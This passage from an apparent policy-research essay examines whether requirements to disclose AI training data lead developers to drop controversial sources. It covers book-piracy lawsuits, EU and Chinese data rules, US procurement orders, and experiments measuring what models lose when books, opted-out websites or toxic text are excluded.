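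The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files it downloaded from the two larger libraries, but not any of its models. The company can keep the scans of the books it bought. If buying and scanning a secondhand book costs $30, Anthropic could have acquired all 482,000 books for about $14.5 million, roughly 1 percent of what it agreed to pay. After Alsup's ruling, a wealthy American developer has good reason to want the books but avoid pirated copies. A small nonprofit might be unable to afford even $14.5 million, so without free copies it could have to do without the books.

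Other companies have bought permission. In 2024, HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, would pay $5,000 to train on a nonfiction title for three years, split equally between author and publisher. Meta considered spending as much as $100 million on licenses in 2023, but found that publishers often did not hold the rights it needed. Its employees also worried that licensing even one book would weaken the argument that training on the rest was fair use. That concern, which did not come from disclosure, made it hard to license some books while openly defending unlicensed training on others.

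Licenses don't make corpora much easier to inspect, either. In October 2026 a judge ordered plaintiffs to destroy unredacted copies of a license between Meta and Fox Corporation that they had received by mistake, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), on a website that tracks these suits.

### The cases that remain open

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey* that Meta's training on the books of 13 authors was fair use. He considered the use highly transformative, but his ruling also depended on the authors' failure to offer evidence of harm to the market for their books, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). He thought other plaintiffs with better evidence would often win. The authors asked for permission to appeal in June 2026, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers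 Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

The remaining dispute in *Kadrey* is over how Meta obtained the books. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file usually upload parts of it to others, and the authors accuse it of distributing pirated copies. Meta answers that any uploading was part of a fair use. The October order requires Meta to name everyone who approved the downloads from Library Genesis and Anna's Archive in the plaintiffs' datasets, including whoever agreed to resume the Anna's Archive download. Meta must also explain to plaintiffs in related suits how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it deleted on or about July 13, 2023.

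That deletion came six days after the *Kadrey* authors sued. Someone at Meta may have panicked, or the company may have been deleting files it had already processed or no longer wanted. Meta's later downloads show that it had not given up shadow libraries. Three more author suits joined those before Chhabria on October 28, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026), so further details may come out.

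The suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI, which a judicial panel combined in New York in April 2025, could produce better evidence about developers' motives. OpenAI has admitted using books from shadow libraries, as Van der Sar notes. It stopped training on its Books1 and Books2 datasets in late 2021 and deleted them in 2022. It first said it deleted them because they were no longer in use, then changed its position on whether its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. Those messages could show whether fear of exposure or liability led OpenAI to drop the books. But the deletion came before the authors' suits and the disclosure laws, so it was not a response to either. The New York cases had not settled by July 2026, when Reuters described *Bartz* as the first major American case to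 settle.

### Europe's first case on AI training

Under EU law, by contrast, anyone may copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of data, if they have lawful access to the works and the rights holder has not opted out. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google, alleging that it trained its Gemini models on news articles and reproduced the articles in the chatbot's answers. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance.

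Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union before its judges decide, gave an opinion on November 3, 2026. He recommended that the judges refuse to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He added that the data-mining exception generally permits such training, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The opinion does not bind the court, and in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. Two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

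Szpunar's limits on the exception would matter most to a developer deciding what to include. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he excluded obviously illegal sources, such as shadow libraries, and accepted robots.txt as a way to opt out. If the judges agree, a developer that had respected opt-outs could name most of the websites it scraped with little fear of losing a copyright case over training, but it would still have good reason to hide its use of a shadow library.

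Szpunar suggested that publishers could use the AI Act's public summaries to check whether developers had respected their wishes. But the leading companies' summaries do not name the news sites they scraped, so Like Company could not have used one to prove its case. Vague disclosure protected Google more directly than any fair use doctrine, because the publisher could not establish that Google had done anything it needed to defend.

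### Developers who publish everything

A few developers release their corpora or the means to rebuild them, so outsiders can see what they leave out. The Allen Institute's first large corpus, Dolma, took its books from Project Gutenberg, a collection of mostly old, out-of-copyright works. The pretraining mixture for Olmo 3 has no separate book collection, only web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopedia text. Closed competitors trained on millions of modern books.

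The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich went further with Apertus, the open model they released in 2025 with Switzerland's national supercomputing center. They checked which sites blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed those sites' pages from web archives going back to 2013, even where the owner had allowed crawling when the pages were collected. They estimated that this removed about 8 percent of their English text and 4 percent of their text in other languages. They also removed personal details such as email addresses and used classifiers to discard the most toxic documents in several languages.

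The Common Pile leaves out even more. Kandpal and colleagues accepted only licenses that let anyone use, change and redistribute a work for any purpose, which excluded text licensed only for noncommercial use. Public domain works were also hard to include because few archives label them clearly. Because the team could not verify the status of some text, it probably rejected works that were free to use. This resembles the extra caution Schauer worried about.

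Open corpora may omit modern books because of the law on distribution. Anyone who releases the full text of a modern novel distributes a copy of it, and a court could find that unlawful even if training on the novel was fair use. A developer who only names the novel does not distribute it, so these omissions are weak evidence of what a company would do if it had to publish a more detailed list of sources.

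Their developers also had other motives. The Apertus team wanted to comply with European opt-outs, which apply whether or not a corpus is public. EleutherAI wanted a dataset that other researchers could legally build on. Neither group has published a version of its corpus that it chose without regard to exposure, so nobody can calculate how much of the difference is due to openness. These projects do show that developers who know critics will inspect everything can still publish a useful model. How well the model performs depends on what the missing text would have contributed.

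### Other reasons for missing text

Website owners have been removing text from corpora on their own. In *Consent in Crisis*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training datasets. Between 2023 and 2024, owners who began blocking AI crawlers put about 5 percent of all the text in C4, one of those datasets, off limits under robots.txt. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28 percent. News sites were prominent among those imposing restrictions.

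If a publisher blocks a developer's crawler, a researcher who sees only that news has disappeared from the corpus might wrongly blame the developer's fear of lawsuits. Disclosure can contribute to such blocks, because some site owners will object once they learn that a company is collecting their pages. After OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023, many sites added it to their robots.txt files. Disclosure would cause this loss of text through the owners' choice rather than the developer's caution, and it would affect cooking sites as readily as controversial ones.

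Developers also filter out text for safety reasons unrelated to exposure. OpenAI said it filtered some hazardous biological material from the pretraining data of the open-weight models it released in 2025. Anyone can download and modify those models, so the company had reason to keep the knowledge out of them rather than rely on refusals. Disclosure may even encourage such filtering, since a company can advertise it. Kandpal and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers who warned about dangerous knowledge in their models disclosed nothing about filtering it from the data.

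When developers leave material out, liability is the cause most often confused with disclosure. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that legal restrictions on data mining make it impossible or too risky to digitize local archives. Countries with strict rules would then lack models that can handle their own languages and cultures. If that is right, the loss comes from limits on copying, whether or not developers have to name the archives they use. Competition, by contrast, gives developers a reason to include unusual sources and keep quiet about them. To outsiders, that secrecy looks much like fear of a lawsuit.

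### The rights holders' reply

Authors and publishers respond to complaints about lost books by arguing that a company that stops using stolen copies is obeying the law. Schauer would call this benign deterrence. *Bartz* supports them, since Anthropic had the money to buy books and did so. Alsup also rejected the idea that buying a book later excuses an earlier theft. On this view, a disclosure rule that leads a developer to delete a shadow library is working as it should, because the developer can buy the books instead.

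The reply is persuasive for a recent novel that is easy to buy secondhand, but weaker for an out-of-print history with few surviving copies or a book whose rights holder nobody can find. Shadow libraries also hold many publicly funded academic papers that publishers sell at high prices. A developer may have no practical way to buy all these texts, so dropping the library could remove material from the model's training data that the law was never meant to keep out.

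Even so, the copy was unlawful, and the right remedy may be easier licensing or a broader copyright exception rather than secrecy. The reply also covers only one kind of controversial material. Using a banned political history that its author posted online for anyone to read involves no theft, and neither does using most hate speech from public forums. None of the cases above shows a developer dropping such material because the public found out about it, but this is weak evidence that exposure has no such effect, since few outsiders could have noticed if a developer had.

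### What a before-and-after study would need

To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers would need to know what a developer trained on before it expected to reveal its sources and what it trained on afterwards. They would have to choose a list of controversial sources in advance, match each with an uncontroversial source of similar size and quality, and count how many of each kind remained. The estimated effect would be

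(*C*<sub>after</sub> − *C*<sub>before</sub>) − (*U*<sub>after</sub> − *U*<sub>before</sub>),

where *C* is the share of controversial sources in the corpus and *U* the share of their matched counterparts. Suppose the controversial sources fall from 80 to 60 percent while the others fall from 80 to 75 percent. The difference is −15 percentage points. Subtracting the smaller fall removes changes that affect both kinds equally, such as a stricter quality filter.

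The remaining 15 points could still come from lawsuits or new safety policies, which also mainly affect controversial material. These effects are hard to separate from the effect of disclosure because developers had years to anticipate the rule while their legal risk was changing. Authors began suing in mid-2023, the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the Commission published its template in July 2025. Researchers could start with a corpus from before mid-2023, but they would also need a comparison group of developers who faced the same lawsuits and did not expect to disclose. Such developers would be hard to find because almost every large company wants to sell in Europe.

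Researchers would have to examine the text as well as the list of sources. A company that replaced a pirated library with scans of the same books would appear to have dropped the material, although its models would still be trained on it. Archived robots.txt files could show which sites had stopped allowing crawlers. Internal records of why the data team removed each source would help distinguish fear of exposure from fear of lawsuits, especially if the team wrote them before anyone planned a study.

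Only a few dozen companies train large models, and each rarely builds a new corpus, so one unusual decision could distort the result. A regulator could avoid this by choosing at random, for each developer, which datasets it must name in detail. The regulator could set higher odds for some groups of sources than for others, announce the rule before developers built their corpora, and make the draw afterwards. It could then check whether developers more often dropped the sources that were more likely to be named. To count the sources, it would need access to the corpora under a confidentiality agreement.

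## When governments inspect training data for content

Chinese officials can already demand confidential information about a developer's training data in order to control its content. This kind of inspection is the hardest case for the idea that developers can respond to exposure by concealing, licensing or defending their material. A company cannot license an account of the Tiananmen Square killings from the government that censors it, and defending the account publicly would make the company's position worse.

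### From the 2023 measures to a national standard

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to organizations that develop it without offering it to that public. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and avoid prohibited content, such as incitement to subvert the state or material that harms the nation's image. They must also use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and follow the rules on personal information.

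If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government. Officials can make any provider explain the sources of its training data and supply technical help, but they must keep commercial secrets confidential. A provider that breaks the rules may get a warning or an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, officials can suspend the service. Some violations can lead to prosecution.

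The measures don't specify how much forbidden text a corpus may contain. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, supplied the figures in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003 that Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies helped draft. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which kept the main figures and took effect on November 1, 2025. The prefix GB/T means that the standard is recommended rather than mandatory. But one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble filing its service.

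### How a company checks its corpus

The company does most of the inspection itself, in five steps:

1. Before collecting from a source, it takes a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect from that source, which can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset.
2. After collecting, it samples each source again and applies the same limit.
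3. It filters all the remaining data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.
4. It tests the result. People check at least 4,000 random items, and 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least 10 percent of the data, and 98 percent must be clean.
5. It reports the results to the regulator when it files. Under the 2024 document, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal reviews must sign an in-house report.

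The rules list 31 risks, and 29 of them count as "illegal and unhealthy" content. Eight are violations of socialist values, including separatism, harm to the national image and "false and harmful information". Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 12 are commercial violations and violations of personal rights, such as copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. As written, the rules therefore exclude shadow libraries, banned histories and much hate speech.

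The 5 percent limit can also exclude a lot of acceptable text. Suppose a forum has a million posts, of which 40,000 are forbidden. The company can delete those and train on the other 960,000. If 60,000 are forbidden, it has to give up the whole forum, including the 940,000 acceptable posts.

Filtering by keyword can also remove valuable material. Each company must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least weekly. The rules require at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and moral risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums total only 2,500, so the company decides what most of the list covers, and it has good reason to choose broad terms. The rules forbid the "promotion" of terrorism, for example, but a keyword cannot distinguish a recruiting pamphlet from a historian's account of one.

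The tests in the fourth step also reward excessive filtering. A random sample can contain a higher share of forbidden items than the whole corpus, so a company that wanted to be 97.5 percent sure of passing the manual check would need to reduce forbidden items to about 3.4 percent of the corpus, not 4 percent. The software check is easier to pass because the company can test its data with the same keywords it used for filtering.

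### What the rules do to Chinese corpora

A chilling effect occurs when a Chinese company, to be safe, deletes more text than the state requires. Vague categories such as harm to the national image make this more likely, since a company can't be sure which histories they cover.

The rules also give developers some reason to keep sensitive material. They call for diverse sources and limit how often a model may refuse to answer. The developer writes one set of questions its model should refuse and another it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, which has to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore can't simply delete everything about Chinese politics, although a model trained only on the official version could still pass.

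It is uncertain how closely companies follow the rules. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University that translated the 2025 standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. CSET also translated the draft of a companion standard on pretraining data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found the full text publicly available when it published its translation.

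The best evidence would be the companies' own records of the sources they sampled and rejected. Inspectors can review these records but must protect any commercial secrets in them. The training data summaries that Chinese companies prepare under EU rules are little help, because the EU's template doesn't cover data selection.

A model's answers are also hard to interpret. If a Chinese chatbot won't discuss the Tiananmen Square killings, its developer may have removed accounts of them from the training data, trained the model to refuse, or added a filter that blocks the question before it reaches the model. The standard calls for all three, so you can't tell from a refusal which one caused it.

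Even a corpus that meets the standard can contain a lot of forbidden text. The software check allows up to 2 percent of documents to be forbidden. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 200 billion tokens if those documents were of average length, and a model could learn about a well-documented event from far less. A model's refusal to discuss an event is therefore weak evidence that the training data excluded it. Researchers learn more by testing whether the model has learned facts that its answers deny.

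The rules may also affect people outside China. They don't apply to models offered only abroad, but training a separate model on unfiltered text would mean paying for a second corpus and another expensive training run, so many companies would probably use the filtered corpus for both markets.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government has also set political conditions for AI models, but only for those it buys. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can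 easily see them.

The order's examples all concern outputs, such as an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures. Vendors can be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as test results or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. The order does not require them to disclose training data. If a vendor doesn't correct a violation in reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

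The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the detailed guidance in December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request four things from vendors:

- a policy on acceptable use
- "model, system, and/or data cards", which summarize how the developer built and tested the product
- guides for users
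- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Only the cards might describe the training data. OMB notes that vendors rarely produce all three kinds, so a vendor could probably comply without a data card.

Agencies may also ask about pretraining steps that affect a model's factual accuracy, training done abroad, and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. A vendor that had filtered its corpus to satisfy Chinese regulators might have to disclose this. But OMB does not tell agencies to request a list of sources or to search a corpus for disfavored ideas.

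The government's contract terms have since become less explicitly political. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, dropped a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion from its June 2026 draft, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The draft also stated contractors need not disclose trade secrets.

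The final clause took effect in October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and calls for contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to design and train models that answer factually. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The clause also caps a contractor's liability for removal costs at 25 percent of the order.

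One part of the clause slightly favors developers who publish their training data. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), contractors don't have to pass on certain terms about foreign origin and control if the model is fully open, which requires public training data. The Pentagon's own guidance, dated October 20, includes templates for the documents that vendors must supply. According to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026), the guidance's author reminded military buyers that they must comply with the White House's directives.

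Critics expect these rules to make models worse. A commentary in Lawfare complains that OMB doesn't make clear how a model should determine whether an analysis is accurate. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) predicts that federal AI tools may leave out systemic racism unless users ask about it. A vendor could produce that result at almost no cost by editing the system prompt for the government's version alone. Removing books about racism from the corpus would require training a new model, and might lead to the inaccurate answers about history that the order forbids. The American rules therefore give vendors a reason to adjust their models' outputs but little reason to change the training data.

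### Publication and inspection compared

| | Publishing sources (EU and California) | Inspecting content (China) | Reviewing outputs (US procurement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | Anyone | Regulators, in confidence | The agency buying the model |
| What they judge | Whether the developer described its data adequately | Whether the data contains forbidden content | Whether the answers are truthful and neutral |
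| Penalty | A fine for poor disclosure | Suspension of the service, and sometimes prosecution | Loss of the contract, plus removal costs |

A developer can comply with a publication rule by accurately describing training data full of histories banned in China, but it would be admitting a violation if it gave the same description under China's rules. The Chinese state orders companies to exclude this material and can punish those that disobey, so exclusion in China is poor evidence that the EU's public summaries will have the same effect.

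In 2024, TC260 treated publication and inspection separately. It recommended that companies publish a summary of the parts of their corpora that involve intellectual property, while the full safety report went to the regulator. The main text of the 2025 standard leaves out the recommendation to publish.

### A public list in hostile hands

The distinction would matter less if powerful readers could use a public list the way an inspector would. If a developer published the full list of top domains that the EU template requires, a hostile government could check it against its own list of blocked websites in minutes. This would be especially convenient for China, whose standard treats a domain name as a source.

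But China can already demand this information from companies that serve its public. The list would be more useful to a government that can block a foreign chatbot but can't make its developer hand over records. The list still would not show how many forbidden pages the developer had kept after filtering, or which sites it had obtained through Common Crawl. But one domain name might be enough for a government that only wanted an excuse to block the chatbot.

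An American attorney general would face stricter legal limits. The First Amendment would make it hard to punish a company for training on lawful political text, but an investigation can be expensive even if it fails. In Texas, Matt Krause had to ask school districts which of the 850 books on his list they owned. With a public list of training domains, an official with a similar list of websites could check for matches without asking, then demand internal records from the companies that had used them. State enforcement offices are also gaining technical expertise. New York's attorney general created a unit for AI safety laws in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, although its announced duties don't include judging developers' choice of sources.

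Customers need no legal authority to boycott a developer, and the First Amendment doesn't restrict them. Organizers would need only one notorious website on the developer's list. But if every large developer published a list, many of the same websites would appear on all of them, because the companies scrape much of the same web. Customers who left one company over a racist forum might find that its competitors had used it too. The pressure would be greatest on a developer that published before its rivals or was the only one to use a particular site. That developer could still defend its choice publicly and let customers decide.

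## What models lose when controversial material is left out

Developers may drop a source to avoid a boycott or a lawsuit. To measure what a model loses as a result, researchers can train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes that kind of text, then ask both the same questions. Training is expensive, so the models in these experiments have at most about seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Researchers can also test finished commercial models on material that probably was or wasn't in their training data. Those results apply to models people use, but outsiders can rarely confirm what the data contained.

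The researchers cited in this section removed or added training text to study copyright, toxicity or safety, and none of them tested the effects of disclosure. Their results suggest what a developer would lose if it removed the same text for fear of exposure.

### Norwegian books and newspapers

In late 2023, organizations representing Norwegian publishers told their government they wanted compensation if developers trained language models on their material. The culture ministry asked the National Library to find out how much such text improves a model. The library has digitized almost every Norwegian book and about 85 percent of the country's newspapers, and the rights holders agreed to the study. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), by de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, describes the project, called Mímir, which produced 17 models with seven billion parameters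 each.

The "base" corpus held 40 billion words of web text, code, government reports and works out of copyright. The "extended" corpus held 82 billion words and included the publishers' books and newspapers. The team trained a model on each for the same number of steps, then tested both on 28 tasks covering skills such as reading comprehension, world knowledge and translation. It also trained the finished base model further on particular kinds of protected text.

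| Protected text added | Change in average score compared with the base model |
|---|---|
| All of it, from the start of training | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Protected text seems to have helped, but the comparison also reflects the amount of text, because the extended corpus was twice as large as the base corpus. Publishers supplied only about 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words. Much of the rest was foreign-language text that the team added to keep the languages in proportion. The models trained on particular kinds of text also had 10,000 more training steps than the base model. The extra steps alone probably don't explain the gains, since the fiction model had them too and got worse.

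The result for fiction partly depends on the choice of tests. The model trained on novels wrote more varied prose, but few of the tasks rewarded that, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and plot comprehension. A developer that relied on the existing scores would conclude that leaving out novels would not make its model worse.

The gain almost disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of training one from scratch. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral 7B may have already learned from so much text that more brought little benefit, or that its original corpus may have included similar protected material. Mistral hasn't disclosed enough about its data for anyone to tell which explanation is right.

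Frontier models resemble the Mistral version more than the one trained from scratch, because they are trained on enormous multilingual corpora. One country's books and newspapers probably improve them only slightly on average. A developer building a model mainly for Norwegian, or for a language with even less text online, would lose more by leaving them out.

When the team told its partners what the study had found about the value of the data, some rights holders responded by asking to reinterpret the agreements that covered newspapers in the base corpus. The team could no longer release its models, so it removed about a billion words of newspaper text and trained replacements, which performed about as well.

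### What models remember of pirated books

Average scores are a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular book. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested commercial models on 12,916 books, about half of them in the pirated collection Books3. They took up to 100 short passages from each book, blanked out a name in each and asked the model to supply it. In one passage from *The Lightning Thief*, a character pulls his feet up onto a branch, and someone who has not read the book could hardly guess that the answer is Grover.

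Books3 might contain better-known books, which would raise the scores even if no developer had trained on it. Jia and Nagaraj tried to address this by using publication dates. Almost 14 percent of the collection's titles date from 2013 and 2014 alone, probably because the pirate site that supplied them was especially active in those years. The researchers compared books from years that Books3 covers well with books from years it covers poorly, assuming that a book's publication year affects a model's score only by changing the book's chance of being in Books3.

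Researchers estimated that a book's presence in Books3 raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo by 2.8 percentage points from an average of about 12 percent, a relative gain of 23 percent. The relative gain was 21 percent for GPT-4o, 9 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and 7 percent for both Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The eight-billion-parameter Llama showed no effect. The gains were larger for obscure books than for popular ones. For books with more than 1,000 online reviews, the effect was negative, which the researchers call puzzling.

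The pattern for obscure books makes sense, because a model can learn about a bestseller from reviews, summaries and quotations. If a developer drops a pirated library, its models will therefore lose the most knowledge about books that few people have written about. The difference between the two Llama models also matters for premise 4, because a small model may not retain minor details even of books it trained on. Experiments on small models could therefore miss a loss that would appear in a large one.

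The assumption about publication years may not hold. Books from 2021 to 2023 had little time to attract reviews and quotations before developers collected their data, so models might have learned less about them regardless of Books3. Llama and Claude may also have been trained on many of the comparison books, which were supposed to be missing from their training data. Jia and Nagaraj obtained the full text of their sample from the shadow library Library Genesis, which both Meta and Anthropic had downloaded. If those companies trained on it, the measured effect for their models would be too small.

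Matthew Sag, a law professor, makes a more basic objection in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*. He argues that filling in a masked name measures memorization, and that the study mislabels this as performance. A model that recalls more names from novels is not necessarily better at translating, summarizing or following instructions. Sag is right that the result is almost no evidence of general ability, but premise 4 is about knowledge, which includes knowledge of specific books. It is still unknown whether a model that can't supply a character's name also gives a worse account of what the book argues.

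### Websites that opted out of training

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested removing a broader class of contested text, namely pages from websites whose owners block AI crawlers. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that blocked any crawler on a list in January 2025. This cut the text by 8 percent. News, science and health sites lost the most pages.

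The team trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of each version. Across ten standard tests, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 percent and the one trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8 percent. The second model's lead depends on one test, Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the model trained on everything leads by 41.4 to 41.1 percent. Both differences are too small to matter.

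The researchers then also removed 1,158 news publishers, and the average was 42.6 percent. They saw no drop even on questions about recent changes in facts and about political claims, where they expected newspapers to help. One reason is that other sites republish the news. In the full corpus, 0.354 percent of documents shared a run of 50 words with a *New York Times* page. Removing blocked sites lowered that share only to 0.267 percent, about three-quarters of the original figure.

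Leaving out blocked sites hurt performance in narrower subjects. The model trained without them did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to deceive language models. In another experiment, the team trained a model on 100 billion more tokens after its first 1.6 trillion, with or without the blocked medical sites. Including them raised the score on a test of biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. Adding back blocked news or mathematics and science sites had no consistent effect. But the medical sites supplied about ten billion tokens and the news sites only about one billion, so the amount of text may explain part of the difference.

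Fan and colleagues acknowledge that small models memorize less than large ones and give noisier results. Their comparison also misses some of the loss. FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt, so websites that had always blocked its crawler were missing from both corpora. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a study of Central European websites, found that in a sample from Slovakia's domain registry, 4.8 percent of the sites missing from a list based on Common Crawl had opted out of AI training, compared with 2.9 percent of those on the list. The difference came from sites that block Common Crawl.

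### Training on open text alone

Kandpal and colleagues went much further by training only on the openly licensed text of the Common Pile. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models, called Comma. The one trained on one trillion tokens beat older models of the same size and amount of training on more than half of the tests, and did especially well on academic knowledge and programming. The other, trained on two trillion tokens, performed about as well as comparable models, even though the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach that total.

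In smaller experiments, Kandpal and colleagues trained several models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on FineWeb did best on most tests, but the one trained on the Common Pile did best on the two that emphasize science and scholarship. It did clearly worse on tests of everyday common sense, such as predicting what happens next in an ordinary activity. Kandpal and colleagues point out that personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports help with such tests and are scarce in their collection.

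Little of the text a developer would lose by avoiding all copyright risk is controversial. People who write about gardening or football online rarely attach an open license, so the developer would lose their writing along with pirated novels. Disclosure alone would be unlikely to make a developer avoid all copyright risk, because nearly all its competitors also train on ordinary web text.

The Comma models are good evidence that a developer can train a useful model without unlicensed text, but only with a limited amount of training. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, outperformed them on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues do not consider that a fair comparison, since Qwen3 saw 18 to 36 times as much text. It still points to a practical limit, because a developer that wanted to train on tens of trillions of tokens would run out of good open text and have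 to repeat it many times.

### Offensive text

Filters for offensive material provide some of the best evidence for premise 3, the claim that some of the excluded text is lawful and valuable. The C4 dataset, which Google researchers made from a 2019 web crawl, originally left out every page with a word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues estimated that the list had removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6 percent in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also especially likely to be removed, although many contained nothing offensive. Only about a third of the removed pages the researchers examined were mainly sexual.

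The percentages are rough because software estimated the dialect of each page, but the differences are too large to dismiss. They show how a filter aimed at pornography can remove a community's ordinary writing. The audit examined documents and did not measure what models lost.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how removing toxic text from training data affects models. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile. For some versions, they removed documents that a classifier scored above a chosen threshold for insults, threats, profanity and sexual content. Filtering made the models less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at recognizing it and at answering questions in most subject areas. These losses remained even after further training on examples of each task.

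Part of the explanation may be that toxic text is not necessarily bad writing. In the Pile, books had the highest toxicity scores and were also the most readable documents. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out low-quality text improved the models' performance, even though it left less text to train on, but made their output more toxic. Filtering out toxic text reduced both the models' performance and the toxicity of their output.

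In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on offensive text can help developers make a model more polite. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 and took up to 25 percent of the data from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme abuse. As the 4chan share rose, the models got better at detecting toxicity but, without further treatment, also wrote more toxic text.

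The researchers then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. They used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with toxic text while it writes. They also used supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on good examples, and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of responses to prompts designed to test for it.

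| Treatment | Trained without 4chan | Trained with 10 percent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on very little abusive text represents abuse in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing it disturbs those ideas too. With more examples, the model forms a more distinct concept of toxicity, which is easier to suppress. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated toxic from harmless text more accurately in the model whose training data included 4chan.

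The benefit of including 4chan data varied a lot with the treatment. Strong steering almost eliminated toxic output but left the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Adding more than 10 percent 4chan data reversed some of the improvement under steering. Supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to what commercial developers do, gained less than two points from the 4chan data.

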